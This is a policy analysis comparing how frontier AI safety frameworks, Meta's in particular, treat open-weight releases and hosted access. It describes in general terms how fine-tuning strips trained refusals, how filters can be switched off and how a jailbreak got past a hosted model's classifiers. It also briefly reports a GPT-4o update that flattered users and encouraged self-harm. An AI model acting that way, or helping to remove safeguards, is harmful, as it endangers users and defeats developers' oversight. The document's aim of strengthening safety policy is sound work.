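# How frontier safety frameworks treat the release of model weights and hosted access

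## Safety frameworks, hosted models and released weights

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how it will judge whether its most advanced models have become dangerous, and what it will do if they have. These policies focus on severe dangers, mainly help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

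Much of the protection these companies promise works only while the model runs on computers the company controls. Some of them also release model weights for anyone to download, and doing so gives up most of their ability to intervene later. Their frameworks therefore need to address whether a model that is safe enough to offer as a hosted service is also safe enough to release.

### Weights, hosted models and open releases

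A model's weights, or parameters, are the long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model gives useful output. Producing them is extremely expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's size as 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, and its training time as 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The file takes about an hour and a half to download at 100 megabits a second. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, as many laptops have.

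In hosted deployment, a developer lets people use a model without giving them its weights. The weights stay on the developer's servers, where the model runs. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends text through a programming interface (API), and only the answer is sent back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models' capabilities.

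In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. People can then run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer may never learn who they are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the developer can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights and finally to weights published with the training code and data. At one level between these extremes, some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behaviour. Customers can then alter the model, as they could with downloaded weights, but they do so on the host's machines, where the host can inspect the examples. The report also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights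 withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come under a restrictive licence and without training code.

### What a developer does under a framework

Companies name the steps differently but usually follow the same order. The developer first writes down a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets one threshold at the point where a model could enable a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The developer then evaluates each new model against the thresholds. A careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic ran trials to see how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, and also tested whether it could automate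 parts of acquiring a pathogen.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add security measures that stop outsiders from taking the weights and safeguards that stop users from misusing the deployed model. The developer then reviews the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these measures in place, as opposed to the inherent risk of the model without them. Google DeepMind bases this review on a "safety case", which its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes as an assessable argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Someone with authority then decides whether to deploy the model, restrict it or withhold it.

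The form of release matters most at the residual-risk step. A model with high inherent risk and good safeguards may have low residual risk on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights and users can remove the safeguards, the residual risk moves back towards the inherent risk, although the model has not changed. An evaluation of the model's abilities alone cannot reveal this difference. Testing after deployment, which many frameworks call for, also becomes much less useful, because the developer can still discover a problem but can no longer fix it in copies that other people hold.

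Four frameworks matter most for release. Anthropic published the first of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in early 2025, was one of nine that companies added between August 2024 and March 2025 (METR, 2025). Part of the push came from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy.

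### Which safeguards outlast publication

Trained refusals are the protection that most users notice. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and because this behavior is stored in the weights, it remains when they are released. However, further training can easily remove it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far with modest success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse such techniques.

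Input and output filters are separate from the model. They are usually smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic relied heavily on them for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it launched in June 2026. It set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not produce anything dangerous. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, and an honest business may well use them, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone else can trivially switch them off.

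Monitoring, account bans and user verification all depend on users accessing the model through a host. For Fable 5, Anthropic required that it keep customer data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. A host that finds misuse can close the account. Misuse has included using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Verification controls who gets access in the first place. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has no account to close and can pass the weights to people the developer would have turned away.

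A host patches a model by changing what runs on its servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the people it is meant to stop have the least reason to install it.

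As a last resort, a host can stop serving a model. The counterpart for an open-weight model is to ask download sites to remove the file, which deters casual users but not determined ones who can find a copy elsewhere.

Removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, protects a model after its weights are released better than any of these measures. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for open-weight models that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Results vary with the method, and a filter that OpenAI's researchers tested on gpt-oss did not work. Filtering out knowledge of offensive hacking may also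 remove knowledge that defenders need.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Still there in the original file; fine-tuning removes them |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Work only if the person running the copy keeps them |
| Monitoring | Host can review use | Lost to the developer |
| Account bans | Host can cut off a user | Lost |
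| User verification | Host decides who gets in | Lost, since anyone can pass on a copy |
| Patching | Reaches every user at once | Users may ignore the fix |
| Withdrawal | Host switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Filtered training data | Part of the model | Holds up best, though further training can put knowledge back |

Whoever hosts an open-weight model can restore some of the controls that the table marks as lost. A company that runs the model for its staff can filter and log their requests, and a cloud provider that serves it can ban its own customers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which advises businesses to supply these controls themselves because the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Protection now depends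 on who runs the copy, and criminals can run their own without these controls. Even a careful business may download a copy from a third party that has already weakened the safeguards or planted a hidden fault.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Developers with opposite commercial interests agree that releasing model weights is irreversible. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open-weight models, said so in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells hosted access, wrote the same in July 2026, while denying that he wanted a ban on open models. Release is irreversible because weights are easy to copy, as described above. Once strangers have the file, each of them can copy it, change it and pass it on. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they can do this without the developer's cooperation or even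 its knowledge.

A company that hosts its model can instead withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown also affected people who used the model through other firms. Vercel, which resells access to many models, cut off Fable 5 for all its users, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

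Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had shut out Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to the model on 1 July.

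If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, they would have been public for three days by the Friday evening. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, or about 300,000 times in three days, though one person may account for many downloads. An order to Anthropic could have stopped the company from distributing the weights further, but it could not have removed copies people had already downloaded, and the new classifier would have protected only people who chose to run it.

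The episode is much stronger evidence that a host can withdraw a model than that this model needed to be withdrawn. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling such a widely used product, and its tests found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Hosting lets a company respond after a failure but does not prevent failures, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

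The ability to withdraw a hosted model also hurts customers, who lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own. Someone running a downloaded model cannot lose it that way, because released weights cannot be recalled. That irreversibility worries safety researchers, but it also gives users independence, which is one of the attractions of open weights, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model to a neglected language or an unusual task.

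### Release and theft

Weights can also get out without the developer's consent. Theft affects safeguards in much the same way as release, and Google DeepMind was discussing theft when it wrote in its 2025 announcement that "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". But a developer that plans a release can prepare for it by filtering the training data, or by maliciously fine-tuning the model itself to test what others could do. Developers don't prepare models for theft in this way, and the hosted models worth stealing are on average more capable than the open ones. However, a thief may keep the weights private, whereas a release makes them available to everyone.

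According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, including all four named above, still contain commitments on weight security. Publishing the weights makes the same file available to anyone. A developer may treat publication as a decision with its own rule, as another form of deployment with fewer safeguards, or as a matter of judgement.

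## Three ways a framework can deal with released weights

A framework gives publication its own rule, or separate release criterion, if it sets a condition that a model must meet before the developer publishes its weights but not before the developer hosts it. A sentence states such a criterion if removing it would reduce the requirements for published models but leave those for hosted models unchanged.

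A framework can set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends this. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote the guide with the Chinese developer Z.AI. It argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted model, because people will run it in less controlled settings and many more of them can alter it. The guide does not say how much lower. It recommends that developers weigh the setting, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and society's defences together, so applying the threshold still takes considerable judgement.

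A developer can instead keep the same threshold and make the test harder. Before release, it modifies its own model as an attacker would and tests the modified version. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary because ordinary question-and-answer testing shows only the minimum a determined user could get out of the weights. Developers seldom report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since described a similar study of its Inkling models, which it does not consider frontier models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and on biological, chemical and cyber tasks these versions did no better than open models already available for download.

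A framework can also keep the same threshold and test but change what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. For a hosted model in the yellow zone, an earlier companion guide relies on identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. The developer loses all of these safeguards when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore advise against full publication in the yellow zone and suggest narrower options, such as access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer keeps evaluating. They reserve full publication for the green zone, where the remaining risk has to be acceptable even for copies that someone has maliciously fine-tuned.

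A framework can also treat the release of weights as ordinary deployment with fewer safeguards. It then sets the same thresholds and the same limit on residual risk for every form of deployment. The developer assesses the residual risk of each form separately, counting only the safeguards that would still work in that form. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its Frontier AI Framework, takes roughly this approach. Once a model crosses a threshold, Meta has to confirm that its safeguards bring the risk down to a level "commensurate for its deployment mechanism". When it announced the framework, Meta wrote that the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments.

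Under the remaining treatment, discretion, the framework mentions release and may list things to consider, but it does not specify what the developer must decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a clause in which a developer allows that, for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. The developer's example is giving a model with hacking abilities to trusted defenders, which is much more limited than publishing it, but the wording would cover both. Thinking Machines Lab intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, but openly admits that it has yet to settle what evidence should justify the next stage or halt progress. A developer that keeps this kind of discretion may still test carefully, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand what it will decide.

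A framework may also not mention published weights. This differs from discretion, because the developer has not reserved the choice for itself. Readers have to work out whether "deployment" includes publication. If it does, the deployment rules apply, and where those rules require monitoring or account bans, they forbid release if read literally. If "deployment" means only the company's own products, the framework does not cover publication. The company may not have intended either result.

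### One risk limit, two capability ceilings

A developer that applies the same limit on residual risk everywhere will still be able to host much more dangerous models than it can publish. A little algebra shows why. Let *u* be a model's inherent risk, on any scale, and *L* the highest residual risk the developer accepts. Hosted safeguards block a share *s* of the risk. Malicious fine-tuning multiplies the inherent risk by *f*. After release, the safeguards that survive in the weights block a share *r*. Then:

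- hosting passes if *u*(1 − *s*) ≤ *L*
- release passes if *u* · *f* · (1 − *r*) ≤ *L*

In an invented example, *L* = 2, *s* = 0.9, *f* = 1.5 and *r* = 0, though no developer measures risk on such a scale. Hosting lets through one tenth of the inherent risk, so the developer can host any model with *u* up to 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Release lets through all of it, and fine-tuning increases it by half, so the developer can release only models with *u* up to 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. Models with *u* between about 1.3 and 20 are therefore acceptable to host but not to release.

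The hosted ceiling is 15 times the release ceiling. That ratio equals *f*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *s*), which does not depend on the limit *L*, so a stricter limit lowers both ceilings by the same proportion. The release ceiling is also below *L* itself. A model with an inherent risk of 1.5 would be acceptable to host without safeguards but not to release, because fine-tuning raises its risk to 2.25.

The gap narrows if more protection survives in the weights. The release ceiling rises to about 2.7 with *r* at 0.5 and to about 13 with *r* at 0.9, but it matches the hosted ceiling only when *r* reaches about 0.93. The gap also narrows if hosted protection weakens. If a jailbreak cuts *s* from 0.9 to 0.8, the hosted ceiling halves to 10. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that even heavily protected closed models remain open to jailbreaks. Tse and colleagues add that customers who fine-tune a hosted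 model can sometimes override its guardrails.

If a developer knew *f* exactly, the lower threshold and the harder test would give the same answer. It could divide its threshold by 1.5 and test the model as it stands, or keep the threshold and test a fine-tuned copy. In practice, nobody knows *f* in advance. The harder test measures it for the model in question, to the extent that the developer's own attack is strong, whereas a lower threshold relies on a guess. Guessing takes less work, and it may be the safer choice for a developer with little skill at attacking its own models.

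These two lines leave out several things. Safeguards do not block the same share of risk from a curious amateur as from a state laboratory, so *s* and *r* differ between attackers. The limit may also change. Tse and colleagues hold that a society with good digital defences and screening of DNA orders can absorb more risk, and that open models can strengthen such defences by giving defenders capable tools. But they also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own. A developer that applies the limit to one model at a time will miss this accumulation.

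### How much protection survives in the weights

Most of the gap depends on *r*, which is close to zero for refusals and other protections that developers add after the main training. "Unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget a subject, has done no better. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering longer if it never learns the dangerous subject. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. One model saw all the text. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats, which they identified by the presence of at least two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents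 from the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about dual-use biology that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance when they could not compare the answer options with one another. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 24,453 documents about biological threats, the subject missing from the filtered models' training data, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models that relied on protections added after training. Those protections included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, and a variant that also trains the model under disturbances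 designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the protection in the circuit-breaking models, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

This is the best evidence so far that *r* can exceed zero, but the protection has weaknesses. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer the question. Adding circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Training the models on false biology did not convincingly improve the protection and often raised their scores. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Models trained on data without toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than other models. O'Brien and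 colleagues explain this by distinguishing precise knowledge, which is found in few documents, from general tendencies, which a model can show without such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

The attack also took little compute, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect data to be harder to get. Making the WMDP question sets and documents cost over $200,000, and an attacker would need real weapons data, which is harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. That is plausible, though nobody has measured how good the data would have to be. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the researchers' attacks give only an upper bound on *r*,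 since a cleverer attack might do better.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering by also training models against the removed material. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

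For the largest model, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens, and filtering with suppression failed after 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the smallest model, the improvement was threefold. Unlearning after training increased the resistance of filtering by only about half at the largest size. The growth with scale is encouraging, but four small models, each trained once, are thin evidence that it will continue. Ability in biology, the field closest to medicine, declined somewhat. The defence was still weak in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.010% of the tokens the model was trained on, and every method Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually failed.

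Filtered models withstood 305 million tokens in one experiment but gave way after 100,000 in the other, roughly a three-thousandfold difference. Much of the gap probably comes from what each experiment measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the text of medical papers, and a model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer questions about it. The subjects and model sizes also differed. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a general problem of studies choosing different attacks, assumptions and measures. It proposes a common set of nine attacks, which its researchers ran on 21 open-weight models. Until developers agree on a common standard like this, a claimed value of *r* means little without a description of the test behind it.

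Other researchers are trying to remove dangerous knowledge more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents and discarding those wastes good data. When Glarou and Jaggi compared the two methods, token filtering roughly doubled the fine-tuning an attacker needed to restore the knowledge at the largest model size they tested. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers knowledge of a subject into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can then erase. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. Neither method has been demonstrated on a frontier model.

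The value of *r* also depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources close to the developer's own. An ordinary user cannot remove the safeguards from a well-protected model, but can download a version without them if a professional team uploads one. The relevant *r* is therefore the one measured against the strongest group willing to share its work. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because these models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune. This will be less true as computing gets cheaper. For now, a developer has good reason to assume *r* = 0 unless it has tested the model it plans to publish.

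### Three test cases

Three hypothetical release decisions show how the treatments differ. In each, the developer sets its biological threshold at an inherent risk of 2, the point at which a model without safeguards reaches the limit. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Test case | Inherent risk | Residual risk if hosted | Risk if released and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: over the threshold, hosted safeguards suffice | 10 | 1 | 15 |
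| Second: just under the threshold, fine-tuning pushes it over | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| Third: over the threshold, matches a downloadable model | 10 | 1 | 15 |

In the first test case, a model crosses the biological threshold, and the developer has shown that its filters, monitoring and account bans keep the residual risk of hosting within the limit. It now wants to publish the weights. A lower threshold for open models makes no difference, since the model already exceeds the higher one. The outcome depends on what the framework requires above the threshold. A rule against publishing models above the threshold would block the release. A residual-risk calculation that leaves out the lost safeguards would also block it, unless the safeguards that remain in the weights would block about 87% of the risk. The danger is that a developer applies its safety case for hosting to the downloadable weights.

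The model in the second test case stays just under the threshold when the developer tests it unmodified, but an outsider could push it over after release by fine-tuning it on biological data. A ban on publishing models above the threshold would not apply, because the model tested below it. A harder test would catch the problem, as would a low enough threshold. Treating release as deployment with fewer safeguards may fail, even though the residual risk calculation would give the right answer. Under most frameworks the developer reviews residual risk only after a model crosses a threshold, so a developer that tests only the unmodified model would never do the calculation.

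The third test case has the same numbers as the first, but anyone can already download another company's model that gives just as much help with biological weapons. Release fails the inequality. Whether it also fails the framework depends on whether the limit covers the model's total risk or only its marginal risk, which is the risk that this release adds to what people can already do. The two models match only if they give the same help in the same domain after equally determined fine-tuning, because models that look alike as published may differ after fine-tuning.

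## Meta's framework: the same risk levels, with a stronger attacker assumed for open release

Meta had published the weights of its main models for years before it wrote a framework, so its rules had to fit its existing practice. In the first version, the Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it intended to keep releasing models openly. Meta dropped that statement from the second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of 7 April 2026, though it still counts transparency as a benefit of sharing weights. It also changed one research aim from better monitoring of open-source models after release to better monitoring of deployed models in general.

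Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, and it appears not to have issued a third version by mid-October 2026. Meta's model card for Muse Wonder, a recent hosted model, still uses the second version's risk levels, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

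Both versions of Meta's framework start with catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as small groups with little skill obtaining known biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are events that could cause it. Meta then judges how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario and gives the model one of three risk levels.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
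|---|---|---|
| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk there. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | Model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
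| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant uplift. Release. | Model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose a group could make a weapon in five years from textbooks, or in one year with a model's help. The model has not uniquely enabled the attack, because the group would have succeeded without it. It has substantially contributed, which Meta defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". According to Meta's change log, substantial contribution is the new standard for both High and Critical. The change at High is smaller than the log suggests, because the first version already placed a model there for "significant uplift", and it is hard to tell whether significant uplift or substantial contribution is the stricter standard.

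The older "Do not release" rule was less firm than its label, so the change to "Deploy with mitigations" is a smaller retreat than it appears. Meta also planned to reduce a High model's risk to moderate and allowed the release of moderate models, so a High model could be released once it had safeguards. The second version makes this explicit. Meta sets the level before it adds safeguards, keeps that level on record, and may deploy if the residual risk matches that of a "moderate or lower" model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) explains how the company followed this process for its hosted Muse Spark 1.1.

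Meta loosened its framework more clearly at the Critical level, where it used to promise to stop development. It may now continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta itself judges whether they are. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level and also decide on deployment, after a review by staff from several disciplines.

### Five types of deployment

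The first version distinguished three types of release, while the second has five types of deployment, mainly because it separates staff use from public products and adds small trials.

| Type in 2026 | Who gets the model | Closest type in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Meta's staff only | Closed deployment |
| Limited deployment | Vetted outside parties | Limited release |
| Controlled deployment | A small percentage of product users, before a wider launch | None |
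| Closed release | Users of Meta's products, while Meta keeps the weights | Closed deployment |
| Open release | Outsiders, who receive the weights themselves | Full release |

Meta does not name API access in any of the five definitions, although it sets tests for API deployments elsewhere in the document. It also says that some requirements apply only to some types of deployment. For instance, before a controlled deployment of a model likely to be more capable than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment instead of publishing a full report.

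Meta considers the type of deployment less important for loss of control than for its other two risk areas. It expects criminals to exploit hosted or released models for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons, but it thinks people could lose control of an AI system with similar probability under any type of deployment, including internal use. This is debatable, because Meta defines loss of control as losing, with no feasible way back, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch that copy off, but nobody can contain all the copies. Meta's example criteria in this area are also scores for behaviour, such as at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and a person who retrains a released model can change its behaviour as well as its abilities.

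### What Meta tests before it releases weights

When Meta checks whether its safeguards work, it assumes a different attacker depending on the type of deployment. For a hosted model, the attacker can send requests through an API and use the best known jailbreaks, manual or automated. For an open release, Meta would "additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". It makes the same assumption for hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

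For any model, Meta may fine-tune a version that never refuses, so that refusals do not hide an ability. If it is considering releasing the weights or offering fine-tuning through an API, it will also train the model in the dangerous subject to try to find the upper bound of its abilities. This training is an attempt to measure *f*, the factor in the previous section's algebra by which malicious fine-tuning multiplies the inherent risk.

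Meta's cybersecurity tests add steps as access to the model widens. For internal use, Meta tests the base model. For its apps and for API access, it adds software tools and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model plan and act over many steps). For open release, or an API with fine-tuning, it also fine-tunes the model. Meta rates a model's cyber risk separately for each deployment scenario, so the same model can be "moderate or lower" as a hosted service and High as a download.

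The framework therefore mixes two treatments. Meta uses the same risk levels and the same limit on residual risk for every deployment, but it tests harder before open release. The sentence about training in the dangerous subject states a separate rule, because deleting it would reduce what Meta must do before a release without affecting ordinary hosting. That rule requires a test but does not change the pass mark. Grouping open weights with fine-tuning APIs also makes more sense for measuring ability than for judging safeguards, since a host that offers fine-tuning keeps its other controls.

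The protection the harder test gives depends on the effort put into it, and Meta sets no minimum for computing power, training data or the testers' skill. The test also takes account of tools "in the current ecosystem", but a release is permanent, so people will be able to attack a model released in 2026 with the fine-tuning methods of 2028.

Meta lists moving a model from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated preparedness report, the document in which it publishes its tests and its reasons for deploying. It promises to update the report "promptly", but not necessarily before it releases the weights. Meta assesses residual risk internally before any deployment, but outsiders may see the evidence only after the release has become irreversible. An earlier report on the hosted version is a poor substitute. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness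 Report* finds the residual risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and that finding does not extend to downloadable weights.

Meta must also tighten access to a High model's weights and protect them from theft. Read strictly, this rules out publishing them, though Meta does not say so. Meta evidently reads the requirement less strictly, because it writes in its change log that "all thresholds now permit proceeding with sufficient mitigations" and makes no exception for open release. It could argue that the duty to guard the weights ends once safeguards have reduced the risk, but that argument works only if people cannot remove the safeguards from the weights.

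### The 75% rule for hacking

Meta first gives a model "simple" hacking challenges, which involve breaking into a single machine with few defences or solving a self-contained puzzle. Meta measures pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category without hints, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is "moderate or lower" and does not need to test further. If it scores 75% or higher in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests.

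The harder tests include breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences, and finding and exploiting serious flaws in a large real code base. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm a High rating. One is completing a realistic attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts without setting off an alert. The other is working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

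Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for a customer whom a host can watch, but it understates what people can do with downloaded weights. If a model succeeds on a challenge with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A pass@10 of 75% corresponds to a *p* of about 13%. A model with a *p* of 10% would score 65% and stay below the threshold, yet it would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Someone with the weights can make fifty attempts, paying only for the computing, and no host will notice the failures.

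The arithmetic somewhat overstates the problem, because some challenges are beyond a model however often it tries, and in a real attack a failed attempt may alert the victim. The problem matters most for work an attacker can do offline, such as searching a copy of some software for flaws. Meta fine-tunes the model before an open release and gives its agents a generous token budget, which should raise the score, but the 75% threshold and the ten attempts are the same as for a hosted model.

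Once a model crosses the threshold for High, Meta plans to study whether it helps defenders more than attackers, to consider giving defenders access first, and to test it again with safeguards in place. Meta's examples of these safeguards are classifiers, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. All of them require a provider to host the model, so for a model that people download, the second test would give much the same result as the first.

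### Refusal rates on a model that anyone can retrain

For biology, Meta gives a numerical example of adequate safeguards using BioTIER, a refusal test that includes information useful for developing biological weapons. A model above the "moderate or lower" level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a "typical" set. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them where the deployment context increases the risk.

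Some leading hosted models would miss the first figure. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives scores of 98.0 for Muse Spark and 95.4 for both its Contemplating variant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but 74.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 61.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second figure is undemanding, because a model can meet it while answering six in ten dangerous requests under a successful attack. A host can tolerate some of these answers if filters and account bans catch most of the rest.

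After a release, the score applies only to the file as Meta published it, not to retrained copies. A business can still use it to get some idea of how the model will treat its customers, and it indicates how much a casual user will get from the model. But a small group with little skill, like the attackers in one of Meta's scenarios, can download a retrained copy.

Whether the 40% criterion limits open-weight release therefore depends on which attacks Meta counts as typical. If it counts only jailbreaks, a model could meet the criterion and lose all its refusals within a day of release. If it also counts fine-tuning, trained refusals would almost certainly fail, and the criterion would block the release. I think the second reading is better, because Meta requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy" and lists continued training as one such attack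 for open weights. The passage on BioTIER doesn't mention weights, though, so Meta's intent is unclear.

Even on that reading, 40% would be far too little. If refusals that survived fine-tuning blocked 40% of the risk, the model in the first test case, with an inherent risk of 10, would have a risk of 10 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 9 after release, against a limit of 2. A refusal rate is not a share of risk, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

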